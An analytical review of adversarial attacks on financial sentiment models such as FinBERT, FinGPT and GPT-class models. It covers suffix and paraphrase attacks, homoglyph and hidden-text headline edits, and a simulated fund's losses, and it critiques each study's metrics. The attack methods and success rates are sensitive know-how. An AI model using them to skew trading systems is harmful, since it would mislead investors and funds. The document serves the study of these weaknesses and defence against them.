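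Once someone has found a trigger, anyone can reuse it without access to the model, and Wallace and colleagues found that their triggers also worked on other models. But a reader would notice "zoning tapping fiennes" at the top of a press release, and a firm that discovered the trigger could easily block it. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later project that builds on the method, attributes the nonsense to the search updating each word separately, and mentions newer methods that generate the whole phrase together to make it more natural.

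The quote-tweet attack in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* also adds text, but the addition looks ordinary because it copies a real tweet. The program has to choose a tweet, a word in it and a synonym. It represents these choices by three sets of yes-or-no variables: m_i for tweet i, z_ij for word j in that tweet, and u_ijk for synonym k of that word. With c for the real tweets, c' for the altered copies and p for the price data, which the attacker cannot touch, the problem is

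minimize over m, z, u: L(c ∪ c', p)

subject to Σ_i m_i ≤ b_s, Σ_j z_ij ≤ b_w for each tweet, and Σ_k u_ijk = 1 for each word

L is the attack's loss, which falls as the model moves towards a wrong prediction. The budgets b_s and b_w limit how many tweets the attack selects and how many words it changes in each; both are 1 in the main experiment. Yes-or-no variables have no gradient, so the attack lets them take fractional values, adjusts them by gradient descent and then rounds the largest to "yes". Computing these gradients requires access to the model's internals, so this is a white-box attack.

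The researchers attacked three models: Stocknet, FinGRU and FinLSTM. These combine tweets with past prices to predict whether a share will rise or fall the next day, so they are not strictly sentiment models. The data covered 88 shares from 2014 to 2016. The attack success rate is the percentage of correct predictions that the added tweet made wrong. The main solver achieved 16.8% on Stocknet, 16.4% on FinGRU and 16.5% on FinLSTM, compared with 4.5%, 5.1% and 11.9% for random edits. On FinLSTM, random edits to a copied tweet were therefore more than 70% as successful as the solver's edits. Larger attack budgets helped only a little. Replacing the original tweet worked far better than adding a second one, but an ordinary Twitter user can't do that.

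The altered tweets do not always keep their meaning. In the paper's leading example, a tweet about the mining company BHP says that details of a demerger should be "filled in" on Tuesday. The attack changes this to "exercised in", which flips Stocknet's prediction from up to down. A reader would probably take the phrase for a typing error and might well judge the news as they would have from the original tweet.

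To estimate the financial damage, the researchers simulated an investor who started with $10,000, bought the shares that Stocknet predicted would rise, and sold them the next day. Even without the attack, the portfolio fell to 75% of its starting value. With the attack, it fell to 43%. The reported "32% additional loss" is the difference between these two figures, or $3,200 of the original $10,000. Relative to the $7,500 the investor would have had without the attack, the loss is about 43%.

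The paper's title makes the attack sound easier than it was. Each altered tweet targets one stock on one day, so the simulated loss took a long series of tweets. The researchers also report attacking only predictions that turned out to be correct. If the simulation followed the same rule, its attacker knew in advance which predictions would be correct. A real attacker could not know this and would sometimes turn a wrong prediction into a correct one, making the investor money.

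### ChameleonAttack

*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports much higher success rates on financial text with ChameleonAttack, which adds a suffix to the input. Like the quote-tweet attack, it replaces a discrete problem with a continuous one, but it can use any token in the vocabulary, not just synonyms.

The first stage looks for a suffix of tokens that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong output. Each position in the suffix holds a weight for every token in the vocabulary, and these weights are zero or more and add up to 1. A real token has all the weight on one entry. If a position has 0.6 on "rose" and 0.4 on "fell", it is a blend that can't be written as text, but the model can still process it by mixing the two embeddings. Gradient descent can then improve the weights a little at a time.

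Write L*_D for the lowest loss that any suffix of real tokens can reach and L*_C for the lowest loss when blends are also allowed. Liu and colleagues prove that

L*_C ≤ L*_D

Every sequence of real tokens is also a permitted set of weights, so the continuous search includes every discrete option, and the best blend is at least as good as the best real suffix. The attacker needs a real suffix, though, and none is guaranteed to come close to the best blend. Gradient descent may not find the best blend either.

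Simply choosing the heaviest token in each position often ruins the attack. ChameleonAttack instead reduces the number of tokens in each blend gradually. It sets the target number to

S = e^k

where k is the number of tokens in the desired output that the model still gets wrong. If the desired output is a single label, S is e, or about 2.72, while the attack is failing, and 1 once it works. For a target of 2.72, the program keeps three tokens 72% of the time and two the rest of the time. On Financial PhraseBank, the full method succeeded against FinBERT 92.5% of the time. Choosing the heaviest token directly reduced this to 72.8%, and a random suffix to 12.3%.

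The first stage tends to produce gibberish. The second stage translates it into fluent English using a fine-tuned version of T5, a language model that converts one text into another. This raised the average naturalness score from 1.3 to 4.5 out of 5 and lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point.

The 93.4% in the abstract is the highest of 32 results, covering four models and eight groups of texts. It comes from FinBERT on positive tweets from Twitter Financial News Sentiment, though Liu and colleagues do not specify which FinBERT they used. The other results range from 84.5% to 93.3%, so quoting the highest exaggerates only slightly. Liu and colleagues define the success rate as the number of successful compromises divided by the number of texts in the dataset. This includes texts that the model may have labelled wrongly before the attack, whereas the quote-tweet study counted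 only correct predictions. In another experiment, on financial agents (programs that use a language model to analyse companies), "attack success rate" means the drop in accuracy. One agent's accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.36, so its reported rate was 0.53.

TextFooler's success rate in this comparison is also oddly low. Liu and colleagues report that it succeeded against FinBERT only 7.0% of the time on PhraseBank, while Jin and colleagues' results imply about 87% against BERT on film reviews. Financial sentences may be harder to attack, but even Liu and colleagues' random suffix did better than TextFooler, at 12.3%. TextFooler probably ran under much tighter limits in their test, so its low score is weak evidence of how much better ChameleonAttack is.

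The larger doubt is whether the altered texts keep their original meaning. Liu and colleagues measured this by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered texts, which averaged 0.85, and used a language model to score how natural the altered texts were. They conclude that the altered texts are "imperceptible to human evaluators", but they report no test with people.

An attack that only adds text can score well on similarity because the whole original is still there. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that insertions alone had the highest similarity of all their edits. The score would stay fairly high even if the added text contained substantive news. Suppose a sentence reports a fall in quarterly earnings, and the suffix adds that orders have since recovered strongly. A model that changes its label from negative to positive may be classifying the combined text correctly,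 in which case the suffix is closer to false news than to an adversarial example. Any such cases would count as successes in the 93.4%, and they can't be counted without human labels for the altered texts.

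## Paraphrases that flip FinBERT and FinGPT, and reversals of meaning they miss

ChameleonAttack and the synonym searches leave most of the original sentence in place. A paraphrase can change the whole sentence, including its grammar and the order of its facts, and still report the same news. Leippold's 2023 paraphrases, written with GPT-3, targeted word lists. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken used GPT-4o, a newer general model from OpenAI, to write paraphrases that targeted FinBERT and FinGPT. Can Türetken's 2024 master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, which Leippold examined, presents what appears to be the same method. The working paper of *Battle of Transformers* followed in November 2024, and the University of Zurich lists the finished article in the *Journal of Banking and Finance* for 2026.

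### Choosing one paraphrase out of 25

A review of the journal article by tommijohnsen, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the procedure for a single sentence:

1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases that should keep the meaning and the facts.
2. A program measures how similar each paraphrase is to the original, once with a reference embedding and once with the target model's own embedding.
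3. The program divides the reference similarity by the target similarity and ranks the paraphrases by the result.
4. GPT-4o checks whether the top paraphrases keep the original sentiment. The attack tries at most three per sentence, because checking more adds very little.

Write r(x) for the reference embedding of a text x, and m(x) for its embedding in the target model. The ranking uses

ratio(x') = cos(r(x), r(x')) / cos(m(x), m(x'))

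where cos is the cosine similarity. tommijohnsen attributes the reference embedding to GPT-4o. OpenAI supplies embeddings through separate models, so r presumably comes from one of those.

Three invented paraphrases show what the ratio rewards:

| Paraphrase | Reference similarity | Target similarity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.56 |

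Both embeddings place A close to the original, so it will probably get the same label. The attacker wants a paraphrase like B, which stays close to the original in the reference embedding but moves far from it in the target's. But C scores slightly higher than B, despite its much lower reference similarity, because a small denominator raises the score as much as a large numerator. Unless the program also sets a minimum for reference similarity, it relies heavily on GPT-4o's check in the last step.

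Leippold and Türetken call the attack white-box, while tommijohnsen calls it black-box because it uses no gradients. White-box fits better, because computing the denominator requires the target model's embeddings, which someone who sees only labels or probabilities doesn't have. According to Türetken, the method works without gradient optimization, a specially trained attack model or the correct sentiment labels.

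An attacker who could query a trading firm's private model and see its labels would not need the ratio, because they could submit all 25 paraphrases and keep any that flipped the label.

### How many labels changed

tommijohnsen gives these results from the journal article:

| | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on PhraseBank before the attack | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on PhraseBank after the attack | 71.0% | 78.5% |
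| Labels flipped, PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Labels flipped, Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | low forties |
| Labels flipped, SEntFiN | 50% | low forties |

The attack paraphrased sentences the models had trained on, and FinBERT's accuracy fell by 26.2 percentage points. Its label flipped on 30% of the sentences, so roughly nine in ten flips turned a correct label into a wrong one.

On the other two datasets, a flip is weaker evidence of damage. The models are probably wrong more often there, so a flip can start from a wrong label and may even correct it. According to *tripping up sentiment indicators*, a post on the investment blog klementoninvesting, about 40% of cases in the working paper flipped and accuracy fell by about 20%. If that means 20 percentage points, then 20% to 30% of the labels went from right to wrong, and between a quarter and a half of the flips started from a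 wrong label. FinBERT's flip rates of 54% and 50% therefore probably overstate the rate of new errors.

Can Türetken's thesis measures the damage by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted label and the correct one. This error reached 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. With labels coded as -1, 0 and 1, confusing positive with negative adds 2 to the total error, and confusing either with neutral adds 1. A mean error of 0.67 could mean that 67% of the labels were off by 1, that about 34% were reversed, or that there was a mix of both.

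The two models fail in different ways. FinBERT's labels moved between positive and neutral at about the same rate in both directions. A substantial share also changed from positive to negative, over 20% on PhraseBank, though tommijohnsen does not make clear what this is a percentage of. When FinGPT's labels changed, they mostly became neutral. This happened to 35% of its positive labels on the Twitter data and 36% on SEntFiN, while fewer than 11% became negative on any dataset.

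According to tommijohnsen, the likely explanation is that FinBERT was trained mainly on sentiment, so it reacts strongly to sentiment words, while FinGPT learned a wider range of tasks. That may be right, but the models also differ in size and in how they produce an answer, and comparing only two models can't show which of these differences is responsible.

### Numbers, shrinking losses and the word "fall"

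Leippold and Turetken identified three kinds of wording that the models handle badly. One is a comparison of figures without a direction word. Here is an invented pair on that pattern:

> Operating profit rose to EUR 12 million from EUR 9 million.
>
> After EUR 9 million a year earlier, operating profit reached EUR 12 million.

A reader who compares the two numbers in the second sentence sees that profit is up by a third. Both models tend to miss the improvement when the sentence omits "rose" and gives the older figure first.

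tommijohnsen's own opening example doesn't fit this explanation very well. The original is "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million", and the paraphrase is "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million". The paraphrase has two direction words, "increased" and "up", yet tommijohnsen says that a model can call it neutral. If this flip comes from the experiments, something else must have caused it, perhaps the loss of "10 percent".

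FinBERT also has difficulty with losses that get smaller. "Narrowed its net loss" is good news, and FinBERT labels such sentences positive. When the paraphrase uses "fell" or "dropped" to describe the net loss instead, FinBERT's label changes to negative. In most financial sentences, the thing that falls is profit, sales or a share price, so a model can often be right by treating "fell" as bad news whatever its subject.

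A single word can also outweigh its context. A forecast that sales will be between EUR 950 million and EUR 1 billion is neutral unless the reader knows last year's sales. When a paraphrase says that sales will "fall between" those figures, FinBERT's label changes to negative. The range after "fall" makes it clear that the word doesn't mean a decline here, though a hurried person might misread it too.

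### GPT-4o as judge of its own paraphrases

GPT-4o both writes the paraphrases and checks whether they keep the original sentiment, and tommijohnsen mentions no check by people. This may be good enough for most sentences, because GPT-4o is far more capable than FinBERT and comparing two sentences side by side is fairly easy. Most people would probably agree that the examples with shrinking losses and "fall between" keep their sentiment.

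Using GPT-4o both to write and to check the paraphrases is a weakness because it makes the same mistakes in both tasks. It may replace "a loss" with "a demanding quarter" and then approve the change if it treats the two as equivalent.

The ranking makes such mistakes more common among the winners. Suppose that each paraphrase has a 2% chance of changing the sentiment enough for a careful reader to notice. The chance that at least one of 25 does so is

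1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 0.40

The ratio favours paraphrases that change the target's embedding but not the reference embedding. Such a paraphrase could be a harmless rewording that FinBERT wrongly treats as different, or a real change of meaning that FinBERT's embedding reflects and the reference embedding doesn't. If the reference embedding fails this way on one paraphrase in 50, the failures could make up a much larger share of those the attack selects, unless GPT-4o catches them at the end.

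Similarity measures miss some changes that matter in finance. *FinNuE* (2025), a test set of financial texts with altered numbers, shows that BERTScore, which compares texts through the embeddings of their tokens, often gives high similarity to pairs with very different financial meanings. The paper gives the difference between a 2% gain and a 20% loss as an example of a distinction that matters. GPT-4o would almost certainly detect a gain that had become a loss. But it might accept a paraphrase that turned a 2% gain into a 20% gain, because the sentiment is still positive even though the figure is false. Leippold and Turetken used a different similarity measure, so this result doesn't show that their paraphrases are wrong, but it is a reason to check them.

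Flips between positive and neutral are the least convincing, because readers can reasonably disagree about whether mildly good news is positive or neutral. Flips from positive to negative are more convincing. A stronger test would show the paraphrases that flipped a model's output to people who have not seen the originals, and count only those that keep the original human label.

### Why the worst paraphrase is an eigenvalue problem

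The 25 paraphrases are only a sample of the ways to reword a sentence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, ask how much damage the best possible paraphrase could do. They replace the ratio with a budget η (eta). A paraphrase is within the budget if its reference embedding lies at most η from the original's. The reference embeddings all have length 1, so distance and cosine are linked by

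distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine

and a budget of 0.5 allows any paraphrase with a cosine similarity of at least 0.875. The attacker looks for the paraphrase within the budget that moves the target's embedding furthest.

To be able to use calculus, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat the possible edits around a sentence as continuous. Suppose there are just two kinds of edit. Let a be the amount of reordering, such as moving last year's figure to the front, and b the amount of change to the verb. For small edits each embedding moves in a straight line at a fixed rate. Say that the target's embedding has three numbers, and that one unit of reordering moves it by (2, 2, 0) and one unit of verb change by (2, 0, 1). The squared distance it moves is then

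(2a + 2b)² + (2a)² + b² = 8a² + 8ab + 5b²

Suppose also that the squared distance in the reference embedding is

4a² + b²

The attacker maximizes the first expression while keeping the second at or below η². With reordering alone, the first is 8/4 = 2 times the second. With verb changes alone, it is 5 times the second. Each unit of reordering raises the first expression more than a unit of verb changes does, but it raises the second four times as much.

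A mixture does better than either. To find it, put the coefficients into two matrices, with u for the pair (a, b):

A = [8 4; 4 5], B = [4 0; 0 1]

The semicolon separates the rows. The squared distances are now uᵀAu in the target and uᵀBu in the reference, where uᵀ is u written as a row. At the best edit, the attacker has spent the whole budget and can't gain anything by sliding along its edge, which means that the gradients of the two expressions point in the same direction. The gradients are 2Au and 2Bu, so for some number λ (lambda)

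Au = λBu

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. In an ordinary one the equation is Au = λu; the B is there because some edits cost more of the budget than others. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀAu = λ × uᵀBu = λη², so the largest λ gives the greatest movement. In the example the equation becomes

8a + 4b = 4λa
4a + 5b = λb

These equations have a solution other than a = b = 0 only if (8 − 4λ)(5 − λ) = 16, which simplifies to λ² − 7λ + 6 = 0, so λ is 6 or 1. For λ = 6, b is four times a. One unit of reordering with four units of verb change gives 120 in the target and 20 in the reference, a ratio of 6. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can move the target's embedding by up to 0.5 × √6, or about 1.22.

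Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the largest λ the attackability index, λ*, and prove that it does not depend on how one measures the edits. The index is infinite if some edit changes the target's embedding but not the reference embedding. Under the theory, such an edit preserves the meaning. If the reference embedding did not change when numbers changed, an attacker could alter a profit figure and the resulting flip would count as a success.

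### Moving the embedding is not the same as flipping the label

A label flips only if the embedding crosses the boundary with another label, which is a distance g away. If the boundary in the example depends only on the second of the three numbers in the target's embedding, one unit of reordering reduces g by 2, and verb changes don't affect it.

The mixture that moves the embedding furthest shifts it by 1.22, but it contains only 0.11 units of reordering and closes the gap by about 0.22. If the attacker uses the entire budget on reordering, a = 0.25 and the gap closes by 0.5. That is enough to flip the label of a sentence with g = 0.4, which the mixture fails to do.

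The general condition for a flip is

η × √Σ > g

where Σ (sigma) is the largest squared movement towards the boundary per unit of squared budget. Here Σ is 2²/4 = 1. The smallest budget that flips the label is Z = g/√Σ, or 0.4 in this case. A sentence with a low Z is fragile. Σ can never exceed λ*, so there is also a guarantee: if η × √λ* is no larger than g, no edit within the budget can flip the label, at least as long as the straight-line approximation holds.

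The ratio in Leippold and Turetken's attack favours paraphrases that change the target's embedding a lot in any direction. An attacker who can see FinBERT's embeddings can also see its scores, and could rank the 25 paraphrases by how close each comes to the boundary. That would find every flip among them, so the reported flip rates may understate how often the same paraphrases could flip the model.

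### Testing the theory on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on Araci's FinBERT. They drew 200 random sentences from the part of PhraseBank on which all the human labellers agreed, and kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly. They used Leippold and Turetken's method to generate paraphrases for 185 of these, typically about 35 per sentence after filtering. As the reference, they used a small version of Sentence-BERT, a model that produces sentence embeddings.

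Most of the ways to disturb FinBERT's embedding hardly affect its label. For the typical sentence, λ* was about 30 times Σ. Both are squared quantities, so the greatest possible movement of the embedding was about five times its greatest movement towards the boundary. In a second version of the test, which blended tokens as ChameleonAttack does, the ratio between these movements was about eleven.

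When the researchers tried every paraphrase, at least one flipped the label for about 39% of the sentences. That fell to 31% with 25 randomly chosen paraphrases and 11% with four. The 39% is close to Leippold and Turetken's 30%, given that the researchers tried more paraphrases and counted a success if any of them worked. They started from sentences with undisputed labels, so the original labels are less open to question. But to check the paraphrases, they describe only a similarity filter and no human review of whether the labels still applied.

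These numbers also give a rough idea of how often labels flip without an attacker. If at least one of four random paraphrases flips the label 11% of the time, a single random paraphrase must flip it between about 3% (a quarter of 11%) and 11% of the time. klementoninvesting worries that a journalist's choice of words, or an AI-written summary of a news story, could unintentionally flip a sentiment model's output. These results suggest that this will happen occasionally, but that flip rates of 30% or 40% require a deliberate search.

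The theory predicted far more flips than the search found. At the largest budget, it implied an attacker could flip 97% of the sentences. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari say the gap exists because the paraphrases barely cover the direction that leads to the boundary, and because the straight-line approximation exaggerates the effect of large edits. The theory also allows any mixture of the 35 or so paraphrases, and many of those mixtures probably match no English sentence.

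The approximation is a serious limitation. In the test with blended tokens, it followed FinBERT's actual response closely only up to a budget of about 0.03, but every real paraphrase was more than about 0.25 away from its original. The guarantee is also of little use, because on FinBERT the bound based on λ* rises to 100% of sentences at very small budgets.

Z is much better at ranking sentences by how easily a paraphrase flips them. It scored an AUC of 0.91 at separating sentences that a paraphrase of ordinary size could flip from those it could not. This means that a randomly chosen sentence from the first group had a 91% chance of having a lower Z than one from the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Z also had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the smallest distance at which a paraphrase flipped the label. That correlation needs some caution because the researchers say it covers only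 the sentences that flipped, yet it uses 184 of the 185, which is hard to reconcile with a search that flipped 39%.

One valid paraphrase that flips the label proves that a sentence is vulnerable, but a developer who tries 35 paraphrases without finding a flip has not shown that the model is safe, because other wordings remain untested. The number of paraphrases needed to cover all the possible edits evenly grows exponentially with the number of kinds of edit.

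### Reversed news, same label

The eigenvalue equation also had a smaller solution, λ = 1, which corresponds to the edits that move the target's embedding least for a given distance in the reference. If such an edit changes what the sentence means, the model's output may not reflect the change. Cioboata and Bildea searched for such failures in the test where FinBERT kept its label for 288 of 317 sentences (90.85%).

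Cioboata and Bildea began with sentences from PhraseBank, SEntFiN and the Twitter data, and a filter for financial terms left 657. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash then selected 317 that named a company, gave a figure and had a clear sentiment. In a second step, Gemini swapped terms using a fixed dictionary, changing profit to loss, revenue to cost and earnings to losses, and left all names and numbers unchanged. They counted a success whenever FinBERT gave both versions the same label.

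They report no human check that each swap changes the label a reader would give. Some swaps clearly do change it and others may not. The first three pairs below come from the paper, in shortened form, and the last two are invented:

| Original | After the swap | Reader's label | Is an unchanged label an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings dropped 16% | Losses dropped 16% | negative, then positive | Yes |
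| Operating profit grew | Operating loss grew | positive, then negative | Yes |
| Operating profit rose | Operating cost rose | positive, then negative or neutral | Yes |
| Company expects revenue of $10m | Company expects cost of $10m | neutral, then neutral | No |
| Profit of $5m, shares jump 8% | Loss of $5m, shares jump 8% | positive, then probably positive | Probably not |

FinBERT's "positive" for "operating cost rose" is wrong whether a reader would call the sentence negative or neutral. Costs often rise when a company sells more, so the sentence is not the exact opposite of "operating profit rose", but it is not good news by itself. The last two rows are a more serious problem. The requirement of a clear sentiment should have excluded sentences like the revenue forecast, but FinBERT labelled four of the 317 originals neutral, and Cioboata and Bildea count three of these as successes.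 If the four really were neutral, swapping a term may not have changed their sentiment.

An unchanged label can also be correct because FinBERT mislabeled the original sentence. Cioboata and Bildea do not report removing such sentences. If FinBERT labels good news negative and the swap turns it into bad news, the old label becomes correct, but the measure still counts it as a failure.

Invalid swaps alone would not change the conclusion much, because FinBERT changed its label on only 29 of the 317 swaps. If half of the swaps left the reader's label unchanged, about 158 genuine reversals would remain. FinBERT could have changed its label on at most 29 of those, so it would still have kept its label on at least 82%. The exact figure of 90.85% is not reliable, but FinBERT clearly misses most of these reversals unless the great majority of the swaps were invalid or many of its original labels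 were wrong.

Cioboata and Bildea state that the attack worked best on positive sentences and take this as a sign that FinBERT relies on positive keywords. Their own table shows the opposite:

| FinBERT's original label | Sentences | Label unchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 213 | 191 | 89.67% |
| Negative | 100 | 94 | 94% |
| Neutral | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Positive sentences produced the most successes only because there were more than twice as many of them. The difference between 89.67% and 94% could also be due to chance, so the results support neither claim about which kind of sentence is more vulnerable.

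Their explanation is that FinBERT attends mainly to direction verbs and figures, not to the thing that rose or fell. The examples partly support this. FinBERT labeled both "profit rose" and "cost rose" positive, and both "earnings dropped" and "losses dropped" negative. Leippold and Turetken likewise found that a net loss that "fell" came out negative. But when "operating profit grew" became "operating loss grew", FinBERT correctly switched to negative, so the word "loss" does affect its output.

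Cioboata and Bildea don't break down the results by word pair, which would help to settle the matter. If most of the swaps turned revenue into cost, the result might largely reflect how FinBERT treats the word "cost". They also infer from the outputs where the model's attention goes, and leave measuring it to future work. A test of whether changes in the number of tokens mattered is also weak, because that number changed in only 12 sentences. FinBERT kept its label on 91.67% of those sentences and on 90.82% of the sentences whose number of tokens stayed the same.

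FinBERT's label seems to change about as often when the wording changes as when the news does. A single random paraphrase flips it between about 3% and 11% of the time, and replacing "profit" with "loss" or "revenue" with "cost" flips it 9% of the time, though the comparison is rough because the sentences differ. FinBERT looks oversensitive to paraphrases in Leippold and Turetken's experiments and insensitive to swaps in Cioboata and Bildea's, but the paraphrase attack picks the most damaging wordings out of 25, whereas each swap is tested only once.

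A company whose costs have risen can exploit this weakness without saying anything false, by opening its announcement with "Operating costs rose to EUR 145 million from EUR 112 million". An investor would not see that as good news, but FinBERT would probably label it positive, judging by its response to nearly the same sentence in Cioboata and Bildea's test. Forging a press release to turn a profit into a loss would be a poor way to exploit the weakness, because people would notice and the company would deny it.

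## Look-alike letters and hidden text in headlines

An attacker can change the text a sentiment model receives without changing the headline a reader sees. One way is to replace letters with homoglyphs, which look the same but have different character codes. Another is to add words that the page's formatting hides. Because the visible headline stays the same, there is little room to dispute whether its meaning survived, as people can with synonym swaps and paraphrases.

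### How one page can hold two texts

A computer stores each character as a number. In Unicode, the standard that nearly all web pages use, the Latin letter "a" is number 97 and the Cyrillic "а" is 1,072. Most fonts draw them identically, but a program that compares words by these numbers treats the two letters as different.

Look-alike letters defeat the dictionary method. If one letter in "declined" and one in "closure" are replaced with Cyrillic look-alikes, the first Turku sentence no longer contains any listed word, and the formula gives 0/0. The company doesn't need GPT-3 to reword the sentence, which looks the same to investors.

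The effect on FinBERT is less certain. Its tokenizer may split a word that contains a foreign letter into rare fragments or replace it with a marker for unknown text, but the rest of the sentence stays intact. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured a similar effect on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, used to detect AI-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters with homoglyphs, about 15 per text, let 13% of the texts escape detection. Replacing 20% let 41% escape, and further substitutions did not increase that share.

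Splitting words into fragments also adds tokens to a text, and FinBERT accepts at most 512. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) applied the same limit to another model and found that 87.3% of texts with very dense homoglyph edits exceeded it, compared with 5.2% of clean texts. A company could in theory use this to push bad news past the limit, where the model wouldn't read it, but headlines are far too short for this to work.

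Attackers can also hide text in a web page. The page's source mixes words with formatting instructions that control how the browser displays them. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for finding hidden instructions to AI models, lists several ways to hide words: giving them the background colour, marking them as not to be displayed, placing them beyond the edge of the page or covering them with an image. A scraper, a program that collects text from web pages, may ignore the formatting and take every word. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) therefore gave its models two versions of each test page, the full source and only the text visible in a browser.

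Homoglyphs fit the definition of an adversarial example well, because h(x') = h(x) for anyone who reads the screen. Hidden words fit it less well. If a page shows "Nvidia shares surge" and hides a phrase about losses and layoffs, a person who read the complete string might also call it negative, so the model may be scoring its input sensibly. The error happened earlier, when the scraper collected words that no reader could see.

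### Bad Characters

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) turned these tricks into a systematic attack in *Bad Characters*. Besides homoglyphs, they used invisible characters, control characters that display text in a different order from how it is stored, and control characters that delete neighbouring letters from the display. Their program starts with 32 random sets of edits and improves them over up to ten rounds, keeping those that move the model's output furthest in the desired direction. The attack is black-box because the program needs only the model's output.

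Two of their tests resemble steps in a trading pipeline. The first used a model that labels the names in a text as people, places, organizations or other entities. With up to five edits, the attack made it assign a chosen label to at least one token in up to 90.2% of attempts. The second used a model that assigns one of six emotions to a text, and the attack produced the chosen emotion in up to 79.2% of attempts. That figure probably overstates the attack's effect, because the researchers targeted each of the six emotions in turn. One target would normally be the emotion the model had already given, so about a sixth of the attempts would presumably succeed without any edits. Invisible characters had no effect on either model, perhaps because the tokenizers discard them.

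Boucher and colleagues also suggested that a dishonest company could disguise bad news in its filings so that the specialist search engines used by stock analysts would miss it. An analyst who searched for "restatement" would not find a filing that spelled the word with a Cyrillic letter. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later showed in *Boosting Big Brother* that such edits could control the results of particular searches on Google and Bing. Neither paper tested whether hiding a document from search in this way changes a financial sentiment score or a trade.

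### A simulated fund and two edits

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov did test that in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026) and measured the damage in money. Their attacker knows that a fund scores headlines and knows one share it trades. The attacker can't see the models or change prices, and can edit only headlines about that share, on a single day. The attacker could be a dishonest editor or someone who intercepts the news before it reaches the fund. Rizvani and colleagues also consider tampering inside a news vendor but think it very unlikely.

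The simulated fund trades ten large US companies, including Nvidia, Tesla and Apple, from February 2024 to April 2025. A language model first matches each headline to a company and then scores it. The fund averages the day's scores for each company, then averages those daily figures over seven days. A separate neural network, trained on prices from 2013 to 2023, predicts the next day's price. The two parts combine as

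signal = w₁ × predicted price change + w₂ × 7-day average sentiment

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The fund buys if the signal is above a threshold, sells short if it is equally far below zero, and otherwise holds cash. Orders go through at the next market open, with trading costs deducted. Starting from $1 million, the fund earned 19.22% over the 14 months without an attack. A version that used only the price forecasts earned 7.9%.

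The first attack replaces letters in the company's name with look-alike Cyrillic ones, so that the headline no longer matches any company. Of nine stored headlines about Nvidia from 1 August 2024, the system matched eight to the company before the edit and none afterwards. Their sentiment scores hardly changed, but the system could no longer link those scores to a company. Across the whole test, 5,957 of 6,012 edited headlines (99.1%) failed to match any company.

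The second attack hides a short phrase about losses and layoffs in the headline without changing the name. On the same nine headlines, all seven positive scores turned negative and the two negative ones fell further. In the full test, FinBERT's output flipped between positive and negative for 65.6% of the headlines (the paper's introduction gives 67%). The hidden phrase can't turn a negative headline positive, so the rate among positive headlines was probably higher.

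The 99.1% is hard to interpret, partly because about 10% of the clean headlines also failed to match correctly. The edit itself therefore accounts for about 89 percentage points. Rizvani and colleagues also report checking around 7,000 matches by hand and finding no errors, which conflicts with that 10%. The written instruction they used for matching asks for a company's ticker symbol, but FinBERT can only return a sentiment label. Some other program must have matched the headlines in the FinBERT version of the fund, and the paper does not make clear which. It is also unclear which FinBERT model they used, since the main text cites the one by Huang, Wang and Yang while the appendix lists ProsusAI/finbert.

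### Differences between models

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other models. These are their results for eight of the ten, in per cent:

| Model | Correct matches, clean | Correct matches, homoglyphs | Polarity reversals, hidden text | Days affected, homoglyphs | Days affected, hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7 | 88.4 | 40.0 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 | 94.5 | 50.0 | 43.0 | 44.5 | 46.8 |
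| o3 Pro | 95.0 | 46.4 | 86.4 | 48.6 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 36.0 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.4 | 14.1 | 46.0 | 75.3 | 76.1 |
| FinGPT | 93.2 | 12.8 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3 | 12.1 | 86.0 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| FinBERT | 90.0 | 0.9 | 65.6 | 100.0 | 77.3 |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing before it answers, handled homoglyphs best. Rizvani and colleagues attribute this to the model recognizing the Cyrillic letters and converting them back to Latin ones. It was much less reliable with hidden text, which reversed 40% of its scores.

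The hidden-text rates depend partly on what the models received. The researchers gave them the headline with its formatting markup intact, and the prompt warned that the text might contain markup. A capable model could therefore work out that the phrase was invisible and ignore it, even without being asked to. Many scrapers remove the markup and keep the words. A model would then receive one continuous sentence with no sign that part of it was hidden, and GPT-5 might do worse than 43%.

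GPT-5 reversed its rating of 43% of the headlines, yet its average score fell by only 0.10. If all those reversals had gone from 1 to -1, they alone would have lowered the average by 0.86. Adding a phrase about losses must therefore have raised the scores of many headlines, or else the two figures measure different things.

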